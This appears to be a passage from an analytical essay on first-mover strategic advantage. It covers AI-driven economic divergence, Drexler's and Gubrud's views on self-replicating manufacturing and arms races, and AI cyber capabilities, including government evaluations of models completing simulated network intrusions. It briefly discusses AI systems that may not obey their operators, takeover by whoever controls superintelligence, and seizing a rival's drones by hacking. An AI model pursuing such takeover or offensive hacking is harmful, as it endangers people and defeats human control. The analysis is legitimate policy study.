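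A gap can grow even when *a* is negative. Suppose copying shrinks the technology and deployment gaps at a rate of 20 percent a year each. With plenty of hardware, both gaps still grow if *β* times *ρ* is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The leader learns from wide use how to improve its AI, and the improvements lead to wider use. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, only the AI that the leader has the machines to run can widen the technology gap. The leader can escape this limit by spending its higher income on more machines, which Sytsma calls a hardware moat.

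He distinguishes four cases, according to how fast investment responds to higher productivity and whether hardware holds deployment back:

| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The gap grows if the feedback between technology and deployment outruns copying | The gap grows if the leader's income buys hardware fast enough to loosen the limit |
| **Slow investment** | The same test applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can build on one another gradually |

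Slow investment with plentiful hardware buys the follower time, but it doesn't turn a growing technology gap into a shrinking one.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters and counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, that takes a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year. Between 39 and 62 percent of runs reached that threshold, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. About 20 percent converged. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start mostly made the divergence more extreme in the runs that didn't converge, and hardly changed how many did.

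Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*, meaning AI that speeds up its own improvement. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat and only 2 through the flywheel, mainly because growing deployment soon ran into a shortage of hardware. In his summary, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

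These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about 62 percent of the runs, or roughly 2,500, a positive *a*, meaning they assumed self-improving AI from the start. Nearly four in five of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of the other 1,500 or so. Sytsma writes in his summary that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", but nearly all the extreme outcomes came from runs with a positive *a*, for which he says there is no historical precedent.

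He derives the upper limit of 0.50 from software progress that doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap between the blocs after the follower has copied what it can. That gives 0.53, which he rounds down. But the two sides of the debate disagree about how much of the speed-up survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.21, and self-improving AI would be present in about 41 percent of runs.

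### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma then tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and making it harder to turn income into new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. He applied each at three strengths to the runs that would otherwise have reached the hundredfold gap. The figures are the percentages of those runs in which the follower avoided it by year 20:

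| Action at a fivefold gap | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large and has a clear cause. Without self-improving AI, the gap depends on income leading to hardware, then deployment, then better technology, and the follower can interrupt this sequence at several points. With self-improving AI, the medium version of denial lowers *a* by 0.04, which has little effect if *a* is 0.3.

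In runs with self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower applied it early, twice as many as if the follower applied it at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that weak early action beats strong late action. His results support this less well for runs without self-improving AI, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

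It is also unclear how a follower would restrict the leader's access to chips. Recent export controls do the opposite, restricting the follower's access. A follower can restrict the leader only if it or an ally controls something the leader can't replace. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may have little left to withhold, which is another reason for it to act early.

### If the assumptions fail

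The simulations assume that AI replaces human labour completely. Sytsma shows in an appendix that if AI replaces it only in part, wider deployment has less effect while people still do much of the work. When AI contributes as much labour as people do, the loops that run through deployment are about half as strong. This would make the flywheel and the hardware moat rarer or slower to start. It would weaken self-improving AI much less, because that loop doesn't run through deployment.

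Sytsma also assumes that the strength of copying doesn't depend on the size of the gap. But a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. He notes that if copying strengthened as the gap grew, fewer leads would take off, and those that did would level out at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out the rest of the world and all trade except flows of capital, so it doesn't include Davidson's German manufacturers, who supply the factories and keep part of the gains.

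The model also assumes that every AI system does what its operators want, however powerful it becomes. If that assumption fails, the leader may not control the income that the equations assign to it. A leader that holds back its best systems until it can trust them would also lose some of its time lead, and a follower could learn from the leader's accidents without suffering them.

Finally, no one in the model uses force. The median time to a hundredfold gap is ten years, and a follower that sees the gap coming could use that time for sabotage, war or an alliance with other countries. The leader could strike first. In either case, the equations would stop describing the lead long before year 20.

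## Power from molecular manufacturing

The leads in Sytsma's simulations take years to build up. If the advocates of molecular manufacturing are right, the machines would copy themselves about every quarter of an hour, so a rival that starts one hour late could have only a twelfth as many machines as the leader.

### How an assembler would work

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calls the proposed machine an assembler. He pictures a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, about a million atoms in all. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape and moves the arm, while conveyors bring in fuel and small groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished product at the right spot, and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

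Living cells contain something similar, the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and links amino acids one by one into a protein. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that an assembler would be more versatile. It could make several kinds of chemical bond by changing the tool at its tip, and force together molecules that wouldn't react by themselves. Freitas and Merkle favour the idea, but they stress that an assembler could not build everything that can exist. They also describe a more detailed arm that Drexler designed later, with about 4 million atoms in 49 parts. He calculated that it might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. At that rate, if it built billion-atom machines one atom at a time, about one in a million would have a flaw.

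A single assembler would be useless for making anything large. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would take roughly as long to build a fly as the time since the early dinosaurs. Useful production requires enormous numbers of assemblers working together, and Drexler proposes having assemblers build more assemblers to reach those numbers.

### Thirty-six doublings

To copy itself, an assembler also needs a tape, a tape reader, equipment to process chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler calls the whole system a replicator and generously assumes it contains a billion atoms. Assembling a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

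The number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds because each copy also makes copies. Ten hours contain 36 doublings, so one replicator would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the first replicator made copies, there would be 36 new ones in that time.

Those 69 billion replicators would weigh little more than a milligram, assuming their average atom is as heavy as carbon. About eight hours later they would weigh a ton. Drexler calculates that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but notes that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then.

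The calculation leaves out several limits that would slow the growth much earlier, including the supply of materials and energy. A ton of replicators would need another ton of suitable chemicals within the next 17 minutes, and twice as much in the 17 minutes after that. If placing each atom took one electronvolt, a plausible amount for a chemical reaction, a ton of replicators would draw about 8 megawatts. Ten doublings later, in less than three hours, they would draw 8 gigawatts, the output of eight large nuclear reactors.

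Most of that energy would turn into heat. Drexler gives the example of a sheet of assemblers that builds a slab one metre thick in a day. Each square metre would give off enough heat to cook hundreds of steaks, which might ruin the machinery. He suggests making small blocks elsewhere and stacking them, which spreads the heat out but doesn't get rid of it.

Replicators also need a design to copy. Drexler expects engineers to design products in computer simulations years in advance, so that the products are ready to build when the first assembler works. He calls this "design-ahead". This is reasonable for an engine or a computer, since engineers can leave wide safety margins. A weapon is harder to test by simulation, because its performance depends on what the enemy has designed in the meantime.

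Drexler later preferred a desktop factory to free-floating replicators. In letters published in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he wrote that such a factory could build large products, including more factories. The change makes little difference to the military argument. According to a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposes production systems that double in less than 10,000 seconds. At that speed, one factory with enough supplies could become more than 100,000 in two days.

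### Drexler's leading force

Drexler expects a state with the first assemblers to acquire a decisive military force at unprecedented speed. Replicators could become abundant within days, and could then reproduce existing weapons in stronger, lighter materials and build new weapons engineers had already designed. A state could also use the technology to rule, which it can't do with nuclear weapons. Tiny machines could spy on people, drug them or kill them selectively, and a government with automatic factories would no longer depend on its workers.

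He writes that in the past a country could lag by several years and still keep a rough military balance, but that with replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal."

A simple calculation supports him, but the advantage it shows is brief. Suppose two countries have equal resources, double their machines every 1,000 seconds and run out of energy after 24 hours of growth. If one starts three hours late, the other has about 1,800 times as many machines for most of the day. Three hours after the leader stops growing, both have the same number. The leader therefore has to use its advantage almost at once, or have some other way of staying ahead.

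Drexler calls whoever develops assemblers first the "leading force" and supposes that it will answer to a government or a group of governments. He thinks that if the result of an arms race looks doubtful, this force will probably use its temporary superiority to stop any opponent from catching up.

He hopes the democracies will be the leading force, and advises them to start with containment. They could keep replicators behind several walls or in space, and design them to stop after a fixed number of copies or to depend on an artificial "vitamin". Theft worries him more than accidents, so he also wants to give people less reason to steal. Everyone would get "limited assemblers" that could make houses, cars and computers but not weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. Researchers would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a hair and a charge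 that destroys the contents if anyone breaks in. The leading force would also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers.

Drexler admits that all this is only a temporary solution, because others will eventually succeed on their own. He wants the leading force to use the time before then to build "active shields", automatic defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Engineers would develop them by staging small battles between attacking and defending machines in sealed laboratories.

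Drexler argues that such shields could work, partly because cells have defended themselves against viruses for a billion years, with many failures but enough successes to survive. He adds that a defender is on home ground and can stockpile resources. A shield would also have a large head start in design if the leading force had automated engineering, which Drexler imagines working a million times as fast as human engineers.

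A dangerous replicator is much easier to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so the threat would exist for a period before the defence did. Drexler's shields also depend on the leading force having already prevented any rival from building up, so that they face only what someone could assemble in secret. He concedes that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with replicators would be hard to predict.

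Drexler reaches this plan after rejecting the alternatives. If one country banned the research, another would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no obvious cutoff, since ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps. Inspectors also could not find microscopic machines. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons. A secret crash programme might provoke the Soviet Union to attack while it still could. Even joint development, which he takes seriously, could leave both sides equally strong but each safer if it attacked first.

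Drexler settles on giving the democracies a lead large enough to let them proceed carefully, with a policy of not threatening any government's control of its own territory. Other countries could inspect the shields or help to build them. But a rival would have to trust a promise from a power that could disarm it in a day and had good reason to stop it from catching up. Drexler hopes that open institutions with fixed aims would earn "a measure of confidence", though that seems a lot to expect of a government facing such a risk.

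### Gubrud's arms race

The physicist Mark Gubrud accepts most of Drexler's technical assumptions but draws a different conclusion. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, he argues that fast self-copying production would make peace between armed rivals unstable.

An arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage. A country that starts a few weeks late can often catch up when both sides use ordinary factories. But replicators double in number each generation, so each generation of delay leaves a country with half as many weapons relative to its rival. Gubrud thinks even an advantage of a few to one might assure a successful first strike. A weaker country might start in secret to get ahead, and a stronger one that noticed might attack before it lost its superiority. Neither could safely wait to learn the other's intentions,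 because both might reach the limits of their energy and materials within hours.

A crisis is unstable if whoever strikes first gains by it. Gubrud's clearest example is the sea, where no border would keep the two sides apart. Each could fill the oceans with small armed machines, and the more machines there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy. The attacker could order all of its machines to fire at once. The victim's warning could travel no faster than light, and in practice would be slower, so many of its machines would be destroyed before they could respond. The same would be true in orbit, where weapons could act even faster. Submarines would also lose their ability to hide, which helped keep the Cold War stable.

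Gubrud agrees with Drexler that a country with a large enough lead could disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties. But he finds it implausible that any country will have such a lead, because many countries are doing the underlying research. Developing the technology a few years early would also cost a great deal, so countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might still develop it soon after those that could. And if one country did develop it first, its leaders would have a few years at most to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state that had done nothing to provoke them. He doubts that democratic leaders would do it.

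Gubrud also accuses American military planners of imagining that their opponents will stand still. Rivals would hurry to catch up, and those with nuclear weapons could build many more of them. The pursuit of superiority would therefore produce the race it was supposed to prevent. In his view, the fear that someone else might get a decisive lead is enough to start this race, even if nobody ever gets one.

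His remedy is an integrated international security system, which he describes as in effect a single global regime. Countries would keep their own laws and customs but give up independent military forces that could threaten other countries. As first steps, he proposes banning weapons in space, settling who owns the resources of space and the sea, and continuing nuclear disarmament. Countries would also let treaty partners monitor their territory for large build-ups of weapons or the facilities to make them.

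### Two ways to end the race

Drexler and Gubrud both reject a balance of power in favor of a single authority over the most dangerous uses of molecular manufacturing. Drexler gives this authority to the country or alliance that develops the technology first, which others then have to trust, while Gubrud gives it to a system that countries build together while they are still at peace.

Drexler and Gubrud disagree about inspection partly because they want to inspect different things. Drexler is right that nobody could find every hidden replicator. Gubrud replies, in effect, that the main danger comes from huge masses of weapons, which are much easier to see. But if a hidden milligram of replicators can become a ton in eight hours, inspectors might see nothing wrong until a few hours before an attack. Gubrud's system would have to control the energy and raw materials needed for a build-up,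 or keep a force ready to stop one within hours. Early machines would probably be slower and need special facilities, which would make inspection easier.

Timing is a worse problem for Drexler's plan. Developing shields, testing them in space and winning the trust of other governments would take years, but he thinks a one-day lag could be fatal. The plan works only if the leader is years ahead or disarms everyone else first. If several countries develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time, as Gubrud expects, there would be no leading force to carry out the plan. Gubrud's proposal fits that situation better, although it requires a degree of trust that he calls unprecedented.

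### Could anyone build it?

All of this depends on a machine that may be impossible to build. Drexler and Richard Smalley had the best-known dispute about whether it could be built, the one Baum introduced. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a family of carbon molecules.

Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose existing bonds would hold their atoms in place.

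Smalley then asked what would do the work of the fingers. Something like an enzyme, he wrote, would need water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. (He overstated the need for water, since some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little of it.) A machine that worked without a liquid would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed.

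Drexler answered that conveyors and arms would replace the liquid. They would bring molecules together at the right place and angle and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and he expected precise positioning to extend what they could do. Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

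Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was objecting to a machine Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's point about the list is more serious. A machine that could deposit only a few forms of carbon might be valuable, but it could not make all the parts of another such machine, let alone an arsenal. Drexler had calculations for a longer list but no working assembler, and Smalley had not shown that a longer list was impossible.

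The physicist Richard Jones made a different criticism in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He didn't think Drexler's machines broke any physical law, but heat keeps everything shaking at the nanoscale, so parts would not fit together as precisely as in a car engine. Surfaces also attract each other strongly, so moving parts might stick or wear. Living cells use both effects, for example to let molecules assemble themselves. Jones therefore favoured soft materials and designs borrowed from biology, and called Drexler's route the "least likely to deliver results".

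Some of his examples, such as a tiny submarine in a blood vessel, are machines surrounded by water. A sealed factory with a vacuum inside would avoid the drag of the liquid and the constant collisions with its molecules, but it would still face vibration in its parts and friction between them. Freitas and Merkle propose a very stiff arm to address the vibration, but that solution also rests on calculation.

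If Jones is right about the best route, the first-mover argument is much weaker. Bacteria are soft machines that already copy themselves, and Drexler notes that they can do it about as fast as his replicator. They haven't let anyone build an arsenal overnight, because they run out of food and can't make military hardware such as tanks.

An Open Philanthropy review from about 2015 found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is possible. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such a system. The Royal Society saw no evidence in peer-reviewed work that the machines were possible, although its report gave the subject only a couple of pages. Open Philanthropy also interviewed five specialists, including Drexler and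 Jones, who generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle.

Drexler and one other interviewee thought that a dangerous form of molecular manufacturing might take as little as a decade to develop, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further off. There was no focused research effort at the time. The interviewees also thought a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise someone who watched the field closely, unless it came from a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Rivals would therefore probably have years to start their own programmes.

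By October 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated an assembler, let alone a self-replicating one. *A Technical Review of Nanosystems*, an undated essay on a personal website, describes technical progress in the three decades after Drexler's 1992 book as mixed. Researchers can position single atoms with a microscope probe, as IBM did to spell its name, and can fold DNA strands into chosen shapes, but neither method comes close to mass-producing machines.

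AI has made the first stage of Drexler's route to molecular manufacturing easier. In 1986 he wanted engineers to begin with machines made of protein, but biochemists couldn't predict how a long protein would fold. AI programs now often can, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on predicting protein structures and designing new proteins. Better protein design doesn't settle whether engineers could later move from soft protein machines to hard ones, a step that Jones told Open Philanthropy he doubted.

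### What depends on the machine

If someone can build an assembler that copies itself in minutes or hours and makes a wide range of products, premise 1 looks very strong. With the necessary energy, materials and designs, the assembler's owner could have more weapons than everyone else combined within days.

Premise 2 would be much weaker, because a thief with one working replicator, its instructions and the right chemicals could also have 69 billion copies ten hours later. Lasting dominance would therefore depend almost entirely on premise 3, that the leader can gain control over others before they respond.

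The first mover's advantage would be smaller if the machines copied themselves more slowly. If the number of factories doubled every six months, a rival one year behind would have a quarter as many as the leader. That is a serious gap, but it would leave the rival time to form alliances, buy equipment or steal designs. A machine that could make only a few materials might be unable to copy itself without parts from ordinary industry.

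If no such machine is possible, molecular manufacturing does not support the first-mover argument, but the same reasoning would still apply to any other form of production that could copy itself. Gubrud points out that a fully automated industry run by AI could also reproduce itself, though probably much more slowly. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, a rival one day behind would have 0.2 percent fewer factories.

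## Power from cyber capabilities

Drexler's replicators remain hypothetical. In 2026, however, an AI company gave an unusually strong cyber capability only to organisations it had chosen, which provides some evidence of how long such a lead lasts and how valuable it is.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

All large programs contain flaws, and some of these let an outsider make a computer do things its owner has not authorized. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw, and a patch is the correction the developer releases. Until the developer learns of the flaw, there is no patch and every copy of the program is exposed.

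A single exploit may work on every machine that runs the same software, whereas a missile can destroy only one power station. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

An intruder can also take control of a machine without damaging it, which shifts the balance of power more than destroying it would. Suppose two sides have 100 armed drones each. If one side destroys 30 of the other's, it leads 100 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. If it captures those 30 instead, it leads 130 to 70, or nearly 1.9 to 1.

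But cyber advantages don't last. A missile can stay usable in its silo for decades, whereas an exploit stops working on a machine as soon as someone patches the flaw it relies on. Using the exploit speeds this up, because investigators who study the break-in may find the flaw and report it. Even an unused exploit can lose its value if somebody else finds the same flaw. If a state holds 100 secret flaws and each has a 10 percent chance of discovery every month, about 28 will still be secret after a year.

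This counts against premise 2, that an early lead lasts or grows. It also gives the holder a reason to act early, much as Drexler's leading force would have to use its superiority before a rival's replicators caught up.

The holder of a flaw can prolong the advantage in two ways. It can break in before the flaw is patched and leave behind a hidden program, which the patch won't remove. It can also keep finding new flaws. A state that finds 20 a month, each usable for six months, has 120 usable flaws at any time. If defenders cut the usable life to two weeks, it has 10. Although each flaw eventually stops working, a lead in finding them can last as long as the leader has better tools and there are flaws left to find.

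### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

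Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million worth of free use. The partners would look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved to three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

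OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, and was not penalized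 for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These samples are so small that two equally good models with nine completions between them would differ by three or more over a third of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is ahead on a second network, Cooling Tower, which it solved in 3 of 10 attempts and which no model had solved before.

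The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* called GPT-5.5 the second model to solve The Last Ones. Both models date from April, so Anthropic was the only company with a model at that level for a few weeks at most, regardless of when the public got access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating because GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the more alarming claims, but OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the model.

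The December results are harder to dismiss because the network, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports scores of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

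AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond. The test shows that the models can get through a hardened network on their own, but not that they could do it against competent defenders.

### How far behind are the open models?

A developer can restrict a model only while it controls every copy. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

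In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. One of the two, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was weaker, but a long run on one of the networks cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

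AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This is a useful advantage for an attacker or a defender, but it's much smaller than the gap between having nuclear weapons and having none. The advantage would be larger if progress has sped up, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may indicate. AISI warns that its estimate is not a prediction of how soon open models will match those two.

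The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with its weights to follow by the end of the month. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, tested the model jointly with AISI and found that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview was announced. But it reached only step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that gave full control, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

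Kimi K3's average result on the network was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which put it about five months behind. That average matters more than the single success to an army that needs to disable one particular radar, because it needs a model that works reliably. The single success matters more to a criminal who can attack many targets, since a 10 percent chance against each of 20 similar companies gives an 88 percent chance of getting into at least one.

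### Exclusive access and the time to patch

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Whether it is long enough depends on how fast they can patch. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and researchers customarily wait about another 45 days before publishing the details so that users can install the update. The whole process takes about two months for a single flaw.

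Developers take longer to patch thousands of flaws at once. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, asked Anthropic to slow its reports down. By 22 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic expected its scan to find nearly 3,900. If those 75 patches took the 45 days since the announcement, patching all 3,900 would take more than six years at the same pace, or nearly eight months at ten times the pace. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because most of its reports were recent.

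*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more general reason to expect such queues. When technological progress speeds up, people and institutions don't speed up as much, so they become slower relative to the technology. A model may find a flaw overnight, but a hospital still has to test the patch and find a time to restart its machines.

The following table compares exclusive access with patching time for a single batch of flaws. It assumes that everyone who gets the capability can use it to attack.

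| Others get the capability after | Defenders get it | Patching then takes | Only the first holder can attack for | Others can also attack for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | at once | 2 months | 2 months | no time |
| 6 months | at once | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | after 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | at once | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |

Everyone who uses the software gains if defenders finish patching before others get the capability and the first holder doesn't attack in the meantime. A holder that wants power over others does best by telling nobody, as in the third row. For six months, only it can break in, and the programs it hides may keep working after the flaws are patched. When patching is slow, sharing the model with defenders helps, but any attacker can still use the remaining flaws for a time. The last row resembles what happened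 when GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, except that both companies limited what outsiders could do with their models.

Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to its programme by June, but it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. A company outside the programme benefits when a partner fixes an operating system they both use, but nobody has searched the software the company wrote for itself for vulnerabilities.

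By November, defenders seemed to be keeping up with the flaws AI had uncovered. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months.

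The centre has also recorded more attacks with autonomous AI tools since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools quickly test internet-facing systems for weak passwords and similar lapses. The attacks didn't depend on secret flaws. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers run the tools on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Restricting the best model therefore does little to prevent such attacks.

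In December the centre advised dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This is sensible partly because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, so the most dangerous period for an organisation that is slow to install it may begin when the patch is released.

### Attack, defence and scale

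Rebecca Slayton (2017) argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance between offence and defence. In her view, the balance depends on who is fighting whom, how skilled their organisations are, and how much each side values its goal compared with what it must spend. This challenges the common assumption that cyberspace favours the attacker, who needs only one way in while the defender has to close them all.

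Her main example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. She estimates that the operation very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. But each side valued the stakes at about a hundred times its costs, so the expense is unlikely to have been decisive.

AI lowers some of an attacker's costs, as the $168 runs against Zero Energy show. It is less obvious that AI lowers the cost of learning how a particular plant works or of obtaining the same equipment to practise on. Slayton's emphasis on skilled organisations is also less reassuring for defenders if an attacker can rent much of the skill.

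In the model of software flaws in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), increasing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When both search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker has many that the defender has missed. As their searches become almost exhaustive, the defender finds and patches nearly everything the attacker finds.

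A simplified version shows how late the turn can come. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and the defender patches whatever it finds:

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |

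The attacker's stock of usable flaws is largest when each side finds half of the flaws, and it shrinks as both find more. But if the attacker needs only one flaw, the defender gains little until it has found almost all of them. The table somewhat understates the defender's position because it assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can search before the software goes on sale. But a defender that patches slowly is worse off than the table suggests.

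The same advance in AI could make the first mover's attacks more effective for a few years and then make most attacks harder. Anthropic hopes the later shift will give defenders a permanent advantage, but old machines that no longer receive patches would not benefit.

### Coercion and conquest

Even a very good hacker may be unable to coerce a government. Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks alone rarely change who holds power, because their effects are usually temporary. A country that loses electricity will repair its grid, and it will still have its army and territory. The attacker makes a lasting gain only if it exploits the disruption, for instance by sending in troops while the radar is down. Gartzke therefore expects cyber operations to benefit countries that are already strong more than weak ones trying to overturn the balance of power.

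The perishability that encourages early attacks also makes cyber capabilities poor tools for blackmail. A state can parade its tanks without making them less useful, but if it proves that it can get into an enemy's network, the enemy will look for the way in. The enemy may not believe the threat without that proof.

Gartzke's argument is convincing for attacks that interrupt a service. It is weaker if the attacker can take over the enemy's forces, because the attack could then also supply the troops needed to exploit the interruption. If an army of autonomous drones shared a control system, an attacker might take command of all of them within minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both drone swarms and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers of rapid progress, and the first could lead to the second if that controller seized a rival's weapons by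 hacking.

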